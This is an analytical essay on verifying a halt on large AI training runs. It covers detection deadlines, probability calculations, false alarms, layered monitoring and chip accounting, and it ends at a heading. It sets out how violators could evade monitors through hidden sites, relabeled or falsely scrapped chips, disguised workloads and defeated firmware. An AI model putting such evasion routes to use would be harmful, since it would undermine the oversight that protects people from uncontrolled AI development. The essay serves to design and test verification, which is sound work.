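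The analysis is manageable for plutonium because the physics doesn't change. Eight kilograms will be as dangerous in twenty years as today, and the IAEA's quantities did not change between its 2001 and 2022 glossaries. A figure in FLOP goes out of date as algorithms improve. It also depends on the data, because better training examples can produce a more capable model from the same computing, and it has to include any earlier training of the same model. Governments also know from experience what a nuclear bomb does, but they have no such experience of a model that nobody has trained yet.

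Which training runs count as significant also depends on how much of a lead they could give a rival. A secret model that only matched existing ones would give a leading state little, but it could let a trailing state catch up. Daley notes that a small, temporary lead may be tolerable, while a large one might prove durable and decisive. Scher and colleagues worry mostly about a model escaping human control, so for them it hardly matters who trains it. Two governments could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree widely about which runs are significant.

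The parties could borrow the IAEA's cautious wording and set the detection threshold at the smallest run for which nobody can exclude a catastrophe. Taken literally, this might push the threshold down to the cap or below it, because people can rarely rule out a catastrophe completely. Starting from the best model already in lawful use would be more practical. Suppose that model took 3×10^26 FLOP and algorithms have since become three times as efficient. A run of 10^26 FLOP would now match it, and any larger forbidden run would produce a more capable model. This rule requires no prediction about unknown abilities, but it assumes, as the halt itself does, that the existing model is safe enough to use. It also understates what a state without such a model would gain by matching it.

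### How soon the alarm must come

Suppose, for illustration, that the parties choose 10^26 FLOP and that monitors cannot place 100,000 H100-equivalents. The completion time is then 29 days.

The strictest standard is real-time detection, meaning an alarm within minutes or hours. It leaves the most time to act and protects somewhat against the parties having set the threshold for a significant run too high. At a declared data center, it might let monitors stop a run before it produced anything useful. But it would probably require tamper-resistant devices on or next to nearly every chip. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for this kind of hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress. Constant measurement would also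 give inspectors more chances to learn commercial and military secrets, and it would generate false alarms. An hourly test with the IAEA's 5% false alarm probability would wrongly flag a single site more than 400 times a year. The standard would be hardest to meet for missing chips, because a hidden site would have no monitoring devices.

A looser standard requires detecting a violation before the training run is complete. It follows the IAEA's reasoning, which ties the time for detection to the time a state needs to make bomb parts. Weekly inspections might be enough to meet it at declared sites. But an alarm on day 28 would meet this standard even though the violator would have done 97% of the computing by then, and models become useful gradually during training. The violator could also copy the unfinished model to another site before anyone arrived.

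Nitze's test requires detection in time to respond. If governments needed two weeks to confirm an alarm, decide what to do and shut down the chips, the alarm would have to come by day 15. The monitors' deadline therefore depends on how quickly governments can enforce the rules. Some runs would finish before governments could respond, however good the monitoring, such as a seven-hour run of 10^24 FLOP on the same chips. Governments would have to accept that they could only punish such a run afterwards, or reduce the number of chips whose location they did not know.

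The weakness of this standard is that it relies on an estimate of the response time, which depends on politics as much as on engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts thought that the United States would detect Soviet violations and do nothing, for lack of military means or political will. A government eager to resume training could assume a fast response to make the system pass. If the chips were hidden, monitors also would not know when the training run had begun. The safest rule would be to count from the last date on which monitors knew where the chips were.

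Detection in time to respond is still the best of these standards for significant runs, as long as the parties base the response time on exercises rather than promises. Real-time monitoring is worth having at the largest declared data centers, but requiring it everywhere could postpone resumption indefinitely. Smaller violations need a separate, longer deadline for detection, perhaps a year. As the Reagan administration argued, a party that saw its rival repeatedly break the rules without consequences would stop trusting the agreement.

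### How sure the monitors must be

The 90% that the IAEA treats as a high probability of detection may be too low for AI. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, wrote in 1961 that the risk of discovery alone would not deter a violator, who must also expect to lose more from the victim's reaction than the violation gains (the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes the passage). If a government weighed only its expected gains and losses, and would get nothing but a penalty if caught, it would still cheat at 90% detection whenever the prize was worth more than nine times the penalty. A lasting lead in AI might be worth that much, though a few extra missiles were unlikely to be.

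Raising the figure to 99% would help, though a system that good would be hard to build, and proving its reliability would be even harder. Catching violators in time helps more, because they lose the model as well as facing the penalty. This is another reason to count only timely alarms toward the 90%. Baker and colleagues also propose six largely independent layers of verification, from chip features to whistleblowers, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

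Once the parties have made these choices, they could write a standard that inspectors can test. For example, monitors might need a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP within 15 days, assuming the violator has up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The parties might recalculate the FLOP figure every six months. These numbers are illustrative, and negotiators could argue over each of them, as earlier negotiators argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

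Governments might want to resume training even if the verification system fell short, perhaps because the halt was about to collapse. On a similar choice over nuclear treaties, the Foreign Service Journal (2009) sensibly advised that if effective verification is not attainable, the administration should say so, and can still pursue the agreement if that serves the national interest. Leaders who raised an AI cap on those terms would at least know which violations they might miss, whereas weakening the standard until the system passed would leave them unaware of those gaps.

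## Measuring detection: probability, delay and false alarms

Monitors cannot promise a 90% chance of detecting a 10^26 FLOP training run within 15 days unless they can calculate that probability. The calculations are short, and most of them come from fields with decades of inspection experience, such as food safety and nuclear safeguards. The inputs are harder to obtain because researchers have measured very few of them for AI, so most of the probabilities in the examples here are illustrative.

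### How long a violator needs

Completion time is the size of a run divided by the computing power that works on it:

completion time = run size ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

For 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% use, this gives about 7 hours for 10^24 FLOP, 29 days for 10^26 and 289 days for 10^27.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes how to estimate the size of a run either from the hardware, as this formula does, or from the model's parameters. It suggests that verifiers compare the two estimates. A developer who hid half of its chip time would then also have to give false information about the model that matched.

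For a hidden cluster, the useful speed is the least certain term, because outsiders cannot see how well the chips work together. At the higher speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the 29 days would shrink to under 12, so an alarm on day 15 would come after the run had finished. Monitors should therefore base any deadline on the fastest plausible speed.

The completion time also depends on the limit the parties set on training size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would make training above a specified size illegal. MIRI's proposal sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25, and two at 10^27.

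### Repeated checks

Suppose that monitors check on a violator once a week and that each check has a 10% chance of revealing the run. One check fails with probability 90%, and two in a row fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If each check succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n checks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each weekly check has a 10% chance of detecting a run, so four checks during a 29-day run detect it with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. Over a 289-day run, 41 checks detect it about 99% of the time. A run shorter than a week may fall between checks and go undetected. The last column of the table counts only alarms that leave governments two weeks to respond.

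| Run on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Completion time | Caught before it ends | Caught two weeks before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 4% | 0% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 34% | 19% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 99% | 98% |

With a 10% chance of detection each week, the first alarm takes about ten weeks on average, and monitors need 22 weeks for a 90% chance of raising one. Monitors can make up for a weak method by using it often. To reach 90% with the two weekly checks that fit before day 15, each check would have to succeed 68% of the time, while daily checks would each need to succeed only 14% of the time.

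A 10% chance of detection each week adds up to about 99% over 41 weeks only if the checks are independent, meaning that a failure one week does not make a failure the next week more likely. A satellite that cannot tell a building from its neighbors in March will probably also fail in April. Suppose that the monitors' method can never recognize half of all possible hiding places, and that it succeeds 20% of the time each week in the other half. The average is still 10% a week, but the chance of detection after 41 weeks is only about 50%, and further checks barely raise it.

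Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a violation will go undetected. APHIS, the US agency that inspects animals and plants for disease, advises its staff to use more than the usual 95% confidence when they sample often, because a 5% failure rate adds up over a hundred shipments a month. If ten companies or states each tried a forbidden run and monitors had a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all ten would be only 35%. To have a 90% chance of catching all ten, monitors would need a 99% chance of catching each one.

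### Sampling sites and chips

Weekly visits to every data center might cost too much. According to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which proposes a way to look for nuclear warheads on satellites, most verification regimes rely on some kind of random sampling. The IAEA's regime is one of them.

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 declared sites are cheating. Inspectors visit 100 sites at random and recognize cheating wherever they find it. They miss it only if all five cheating sites are among the 900 that they skip, which has the probability

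(900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 59%

Inspectors find at least one cheating site about 41% of the time. To be 90% sure of finding one, they have to visit about 370 sites.

Food inspectors use a simpler formula. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, gives the chance of finding at least one violation as 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of items that break the rules and n is the number of samples. This is accurate for very large populations. For 1,000 sites, 5 of which break the rules, it slightly underestimates the chance of detection because it allows for inspectors visiting the same site twice. It gives a 39% chance with 100 visits, and 460 visits are needed for a 90% chance.

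The chance of detection depends heavily on the number of cheating sites. If there is only one among 1,000 sites, 100 random visits have a 10% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance takes 900 visits. A violator with 100,000 chips might well keep them all at one site. Inspectors should therefore visit every declared site big enough for a significant run and randomly sample only the smaller ones.

Inspectors may also visit a cheating site and notice nothing. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* gives the chance that a campaign finds nothing as roughly (1 − κf)^D, where κ is the chance that an inspection recognizes a warhead, f is the fraction of satellites inspected and D is the number of warheads. If inspectors recognized cheating at 70% of the guilty data centers they visited, 100 visits would detect cheating 30% of the time instead of 41%, and a 90% chance of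 detection would take more than 500 visits.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses bottles of candy to teach nuclear safeguards staff that some discrepancies can't be found by looking. Some bottles are missing a piece, which trainees can see. In others, the trainers have swapped a piece for one of the same color but a different flavor, which trainees can detect only by tasting. Similarly, an inspector who counts the chips in a data center without checking what they are computing could notice missing chips but not a prohibited training run on the chips that are there.

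### Shavit's calculation for chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a forbidden training run. Under its scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would save a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips and require the owner to show which training run produced each fingerprint.

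The chance q that a random chip gives the violator away is the share of chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved a fingerprint in time:

q = (chips in the run ÷ all chips) × (1 − e^(−ft))

Here f is the number of fingerprints per day and t the number of days. In 30 days, 95% of the chips in the run would save at least one. To catch the run with probability P, inspectors have to examine

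s = log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − q)

chips. Shavit asks for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Suppose that there are 10 million H100s in the world, that the violator spreads its run over a year, and that an inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes. His method then gives these figures:

| Forbidden run | H100s in the run, at peak speed | Chips to examine each year | Inspectors |
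|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 760,000 | 760 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 76,000 | 76 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 7,600 | 8 |

Shavit's example assumes chips three times as fast as an H100, so a run uses fewer of them and inspectors have to examine more chips to detect it. He estimates that detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors examining 232,000 chips, which is fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Each tenfold cut in the limit takes ten times as many inspections, so catching every run above 10^24 FLOP would require a much larger inspectorate than looking only for runs of 10^26 FLOP.

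Large, fast runs are easy to catch with this method. If a violator used 100,000 of the 10 million declared chips, inspectors who examined about 300 random chips on day 15 would have a 90% chance of finding one from the run. Shavit also finds that using fewer chips for longer helps the violator very little, since inspectors get more chances to find each chip.

These numbers are encouraging, but the 90% is a target that Shavit put into the formula, not a measurement of how well the scheme works. The scheme needs firmware that a government cannot tamper with unnoticed, and many older chips lack the necessary security features. It covers only chips that inspectors know about. A fingerprint is incriminating only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the limit, so Shavit's guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit. An alarm 30 days after a run ends comes too late to stop it.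 Shavit proposes setting the trigger at a fraction of the real limit and sampling continuously, which requires examining more chips.

### Several layers of checks

Monitors can use several methods at once. If the methods are independent and method i succeeds with probability p_i, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_k)

where k is the number of methods. Three methods that succeed 50%, 40% and 30% of the time would together succeed 79% of the time. The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose would reach 90% with only a 32% chance of success each, but only if they were fully independent.

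Suppose a violator has a 20% chance of defeating all six layers with a single trick, such as learning the monitors' plans from a spy. If each layer still detects the violation 32% of the time on average, it must detect it 40% of the time when the trick fails. The combined chance of detection is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.6^6), or 76%, and adding more layers with the same weakness could not raise it above 80%.

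Three of the layers share a much bigger weakness, and it applies to the hidden 100,000 chips. Security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters all work only where monitors have access to the chips. At an undeclared site, only whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence would remain. If each had a 32% chance of detecting the site, their combined chance would be 69%. These three could also fail together, because a secret project that picked its staff for loyalty would have fewer whistleblowers and fewer people willing to talk to foreign intelligence services.

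A violator can also choose how to cheat. If monitors had a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run at a declared site and a 40% chance at a hidden one, a well-informed violator would use a hidden site, and the actual chance of detection would be 40%. Baker and colleagues put the overall chance of detection at about that of the weakest part of the system. *Global sampling*, a book chapter on verifying the ban on chemical weapons, treats each possible way of cheating as a path with its own detection probability and works out how to divide inspection resources among the paths. For AI, extra funding should usually go to the path with the lowest chance of detection, unless it would barely improve that chance.

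### False alarms

Every check sometimes flags a site that has kept the rules. Suppose that monitors test 1,000 declared sites each week, that the test flags 1% of the honest ones, and that one site is cheating. The test flags about ten honest sites a week. If it also flags the cheating site 90% of the time, the share of alarms that are real is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

This holds only while the violation lasts. If the year's only violation is a 29-day run, the test produces about 520 false alarms that year and three or four real ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real. A test that seems very good can therefore leave inspectors spending nearly all their time investigating honest companies.

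Adding layers of detection also adds false alarms. If six independent layers each flag 1% of honest sites, and monitors respond to an alarm from any of them, they will flag almost 6% of honest sites, or 59 a week. Any estimate of the layers' combined chance of detection should therefore also give their combined false alarm rate.

Monitors can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold, but they will then miss more violations. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which deals with sensors that look for damage in structures, makes the point that engineers can compare two detection methods only at the same false alarm rate. Suppose that a test gives each data center a suspicion score. Honest sites average 0, cheating sites average 3, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The monitors then have choices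 like these:

| Score that triggers an alarm | Honest sites flagged | False alarms a week, 1,000 sites | Chance of flagging a cheating site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 50 | 91% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 10 | 75% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1 | 46% |

Improving both columns at once requires a better test, one that moves the honest and cheating scores further apart. A developer who advertised a 91% detection rate without mentioning the 50 false alarms would give an incomplete account of the test's performance.

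A host can also affect how well a test works. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines a way to check naval reactor fuel by the particles it gives off. Inspectors must keep false alarms below 5%, so the host can minimize their chance of detection by choosing the arrangement that forces them to set the highest alarm threshold. The study therefore calculates the detection probability for the worst arrangement the host could choose. AI monitors should do the same, since a company can legally run many kinds of work on its chips, and some look more like training than others.

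The naval reactor study treats a false alarm as much less harmful than a missed diversion. That assumption is fair if a false alarm leads to another measurement, but less so if it leads to a public accusation between the United States and China, which might end the halt.

### A second, stricter check

Monitors can avoid much of this trade-off by inspecting flagged sites before accusing anyone. Suppose they set the suspicion score to its most sensitive level, which flags 50 honest sites a week and catches 91% of cheating ones. Inspectors then visit every flagged site, clear 98% of the honest ones and confirm 95% of the real violations. This leaves one false accusation a week and about an 87% chance of catching a cheating site. Without the visits, monitors could get down to one false alarm a week only by accepting a 46% chance of detection. However, inspectors must make 50 visits a week to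 honest sites, and each visit may expose secrets.

With the earlier figures of ten false alarms a week and a 90% chance of detection, the same visits would raise the share of alarms that are real from 8% to 81%. This works only if the closer look uses a different kind of evidence. If unusual but lawful work gives a data center strange power readings, a second set of power readings will look just as strange.

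Monitors also have to decide how to combine results from different tests. Suppose two independent tests each catch 90% of violations and flag 1% of honest sites. If an alarm from either test is enough, together they catch 99% of violations and flag about 2% of honest sites. If both tests must raise an alarm, they catch 81% and flag only 0.01%. The first rule is better for choosing which sites to visit, and the second for deciding whether to impose sanctions.

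Nuclear warhead inspectors have considered repeating tests to catch cheats who pass the first time. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a test in which a host that substituted a fake would have up to a 19% chance of escaping detection, given ten items and a 10% chance that the measurement misses the difference. Repeating the test lowers that chance as far as the inspectors want.

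Detection delay runs until the first credible alarm, so it includes the time taken by the follow-up inspection. If the alarm is due by day 15 and inspectors need five days to arrange and complete a visit, the initial test has to flag the site by day 10. Weekly testing allows one test by then, instead of the two that would fit within 15 days.

### What researchers have measured

Most published work on AI verification does not estimate detection probabilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate methods by feasibility and development time. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence as unclear. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls it "highly unlikely" that a violator could secretly train a model on tens of thousands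 of small, scattered groups of chips. Its argument, that so many sites would need many technicians and any of them might talk, is plausible. If 100 people each had an independent 2% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. But nobody knows whether 2% is right, and people who work on the same secret project do not decide independently.

For declared sites, the best measurements come from Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They built a classifier that recognizes training from data about how chips are running, and improved it over five rounds while trying to fool it with 20 families of disguise. They tested it on nine models of GPU, the chip used for most AI work. It classified 98.2% of all workloads correctly, and 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised ones.

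Those figures are accuracies, which combine detections and false alarms in one number. If one site in 1,000 is cheating, a monitor who never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. If the classifier were wrong about 1.8% of honest sites, it would produce 18 false alarms a week from 1,000 sites. The lower range matters more for a treaty, because a government that broke the rules would disguise the work. At 43%, the classifier would need several independent looks to reach 90%, but a disguise that worked once would probably work again, so repeated looks would not be independent.

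For undeclared sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, since a program that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The test involved no deliberate concealment, and they think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

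Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that smugglers had taken nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, and put the likely total at 660,000. Public evidence would then cover about 45% of the smuggled chips, though Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million means the share could be anywhere from under a fifth to nearly all. Prosecutors and journalists had years to find this evidence, whereas treaty monitors might have two weeks, but the monitors would have inspections and chip registers that prosecutors and journalists lacked.

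The nuclear record looks better. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the strongest widely used verification system for each main type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. But a few attempts cannot establish a high detection rate. If a system has caught three violators out of three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, and nobody can count the violations that went undiscovered.

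Nobody has measured the chance that foreign governments would notice a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips within a month during an AI halt, or the chance that someone who worked there would report it. Nobody knows how often lawful data centers would set off alarms under a real agreement, or how often the layers of detection would fail together. Staged violations could provide estimates of the false alarm rate and some of the detection rates at declared sites. They would reveal much less about whether a real conspirator would talk, so a 90% detection figure for hidden sites would still depend partly on judgment about how people would behave.

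## Counting the chips

A secret training project needs both chips and people who keep quiet, and the chips are easier to count. If monitors knew how many AI chips factories had made and could locate nearly all of them at declared sites, they would know the maximum size of any hidden cluster without having to find it. Scher and Thiergart expect this to work better than searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, whereas only a few companies make the chips.

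Nuclear inspectors already keep accounts of this kind. They take the material a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure in the plant. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". For AI chips, the balance could cover every chip ever made:

U = M − D − L − X

U is the number of chips unaccounted for, M the number manufactured, and D the number at declared sites. L is the number lawfully elsewhere, such as in a warehouse or a cluster too small to declare, and X is the number that inspectors have seen destroyed. All five are in H100-equivalents.

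Monitors would first estimate M, then collect declarations from owners, check them against other records and count the chips on site. They would then use a chip register to track each chip through resale, repair and scrapping. They would regularly publish U with an error range.

### How many chips exist

Outsiders can already estimate M roughly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up the output of five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) from financial reports, prices and press coverage. Epoch AI estimates that the total reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, after tripling within a year. Most of the underlying estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error in a related dataset that had inflated the total by about 1 million, or 5%, which is ten times the size of a hidden stock of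 100,000.

Treaty monitors would need the factories' own records, which they could check against each other. An AI chip consists of a processor cut from a silicon wafer and stacks of fast memory, which a packaging plant joins together. Epoch AI estimates the world supply of processors, memory and packaging for each quarter and how much of it known chip sales used. Making the same comparison with factory records would make it hard to underreport production, because a state would have to explain why its factories had bought memory for more chips than it had reported. Inspectors would also have to check the scrap, because a factory could report working chips as faulty and divert them. A plant that made a million chips and exaggerated its failure rate by two percentage points could divert 20,000.

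### Declarations and cross-checks

Declarations from a few companies would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders have already located much of it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the global total.

Monitors would then compare what owners declare with what sellers, customs offices and power companies have recorded. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is an example of the kind of gap this could reveal. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. The missing 50,000 chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI says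 it is possible that none did.

Power records give a rougher check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data center needs about twice as much power as its chips, so 100,000 H100s would take around 140 megawatts. If the owner of a site with that supply declared only 50,000, they would have to explain the other 70 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so monitors must know which chip models a site has before they can turn megawatts into H100-equivalents.

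Inspectors would resolve any remaining uncertainty by visiting the sites and counting the chips, and would install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, because it needs access and staff but no new technology.

### Finding the chips already sold

Factory controls would cover only new chips. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could already carry out any training run that a halt would forbid, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month would take less than 1% of them. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia data center chip at three to six years, so many chips sold in 2025 could still be working in 2030.

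Scher and colleagues therefore add a plan for finding existing chips to their draft treaty. Governments would start with the largest clusters, which can break the limits fastest and are the easiest to find. On the first day, they would have monitors at every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, with staff on site to stop anyone from removing chips. They would reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years, although the treaty text gives states only 120 days for all of them. Most chips are in a few big data centers, so the early stages would cover most of them.

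The plan rates eleven methods by cluster size, both for a government looking for clusters on its own territory and for foreigners checking that it has found them all. These are the ratings for the methods that deal with chips and their owners:

| Method | Very useful at home for clusters of | Very useful to foreign monitors for clusters of |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 16 or more | 16 or more |
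| Sales and supply records | 1,000 or more | 16 or more |
| Inspections | 100 or more | 100 or more |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 or more | none (somewhat useful) |
| Buying or storing owners' chips | 16 to 100 | none (somewhat useful) |
| Watching the black market | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | not used |
| Whistleblower programs | none (somewhat useful) | 16 or more |

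The ratings are judgments, but the pattern is plausible. A government can pose as a chip buyer at home, but doing so abroad would infringe the other country's sovereignty. Whistleblowers matter most to foreigners, who have few other ways to learn what a state is hiding.

The plan relies partly on financial incentives for smaller owners. Governments could buy their chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility with subsidized electricity. They would also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them for use in an unmonitored cluster.

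### What smuggling shows

Smugglers have already tested how well governments keep track of AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has required an export license for the most powerful chips and has by default refused licenses for China, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took hundreds of thousands of chips to China anyway.

Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diverted chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI counts these as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. According to the indictment, the front company was too small to store or use most of the servers it bought. A register that compared each buyer's purchases with its floor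 space and power supply could have flagged the company long before prosecutors did.

The rest of the trade is harder to detect. Reporters found nearly a hundred Chinese shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and one seller told them that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. At 250 chips an order, a buyer would need 400 ordinary-sized orders to collect 100,000 chips.

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips have wide ranges because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators uncover about a quarter of it, a figure informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrives at about 530,000 H100-equivalents. As a check, it also made an estimate from the number of sellers in China and the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but their ranges are so wide that this is only weak confirmation.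 For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000.

A treaty would have some advantages over export controls. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so Beijing could order owners to declare them without asking anyone to admit to a crime under Chinese law. Washington might have to promise not to use the declarations to prosecute the suppliers. That would reward past smuggling but bring more chips into the register. Smuggled chips would still be the easiest for a state to leave out if it wanted a secret reserve, because sellers' records show that someone else has them.

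### Chips that report their location

Monitors could rely less on paperwork if chips could prove where they were. In the usual design, a chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign replies to servers in known places. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip must be less than 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer than light's travel time permits.

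According to Scher and Thiergart, the method's main weakness is that someone could extract a chip's key, put it in a device at the declared site and move the real chip elsewhere. The method also gives only a rough location. It could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not that a state had moved it from a declared data center to a bunker 50 kilometers away. This second weakness matters more for a halt, since the most dangerous violator is a government hiding chips on its own territory. A chip that stopped responding would be a useful warning, though monitors would first have to find out whether it had simply broken.

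Progress has been modest. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that customers could use to monitor their chips. Scher and colleagues would tie location tracking to security updates, but they admit that owners could refuse the updates and that a determined state could probably defeat them. Tracking that is harder to defeat would have to be built into the chip. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination*, a forum post, estimates that Nvidia could ship the first chips with this feature in 2028 at the earliest, and only if it could change its designs right away. Because chips last for years, chips without it would remain in use into the 2030s.

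Export rules also help the register, because each lawful sale leaves a record of the buyer. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). Monitors could trace these sales much more easily than smuggled chips, but they couldn't learn from a license where a chip is a year later.

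### How the count goes wrong

Chips that a country makes for itself are the biggest problem. The United States can ask Nvidia for its sales records but depends on Beijing for Huawei's. Letting China buy H200s does not seem to have slowed its effort to replace American chips, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026), so the number of chips China makes for itself will probably grow. China would have the same difficulty with Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centers. Google's main supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A 5% error in that figure could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each government would need inspectors in the other's chip factories, or in the packaging plants that finish the chips.

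A violator could also relabel chips, recording a new model as an older one. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. If an owner recorded chips of that speed as H100s, the number of chips would be correct, but the register would miss more than half of their computing power. Relabeling about 77,000 such chips would hide 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors can prevent this by checking the serial numbers and testing the speed of a random sample of chips.

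Owners could hide working chips by declaring them dead. If chips last five years, a stable stock of 20 million would lose 4 million a year, and a violator could hide 100,000 chips in a year by faking one in forty of those losses. The safest rule is to keep counting a chip until an inspector has seen it destroyed.

The register leaves out ordinary gaming chips. They are poor substitutes for AI chips today, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that one buyer might quietly collect a dangerous number if production grew enough. Plan A would limit sales or redesign the chips once output seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

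### Publishing the remainder

Suppose that monitors had the factories' records and drew up a balance for the stock at the end of 2025. Apart from the total, all the figures here are illustrative:

| Item | H100-equivalents | Likely error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Made (M) | 20,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Counted at declared sites (D) | 16,300,000 | 16,000 |
| In warehouses, in transit or being installed (L) | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |
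| In clusters too small to declare (L) | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| Seen destroyed (X) | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| **Unaccounted for (U)** | **100,000** | **72,000** |

The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so a three-month delay between factory and first use would be enough to account for the 3 million chips on their way to use. The last error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other five, which assumes that those five are independent.

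If the monitors limit false alarms to 5%, U has to exceed 1.645 × 72,000, or about 118,000, before they can call the gap suspicious. A real gap of 100,000 would usually go undetected. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, they would need to cut the error to about 34,000, or 0.17% of all chips made. The small clusters contribute the most uncertainty, though none matters much by itself. But even a perfect count of them would leave an error of about 41,000, so the monitors would also have to track shipments more closely.

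Accounting for chips gets harder as the stock grows. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity recently increased 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026, and the same percentage errors would add up to almost 190,000. A halt that also slowed chip production would make the chips easier to account for.

Published figures for U should include the error range because U is only an estimate of what might be missing. Poor records alone can make U large, and U can be small despite a violation if someone has falsified both the production and scrap records. The monitors should therefore investigate the largest discrepancies at individual companies instead of waiting for the total to pass a threshold.

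### What Plan A's missing 1.5% could train
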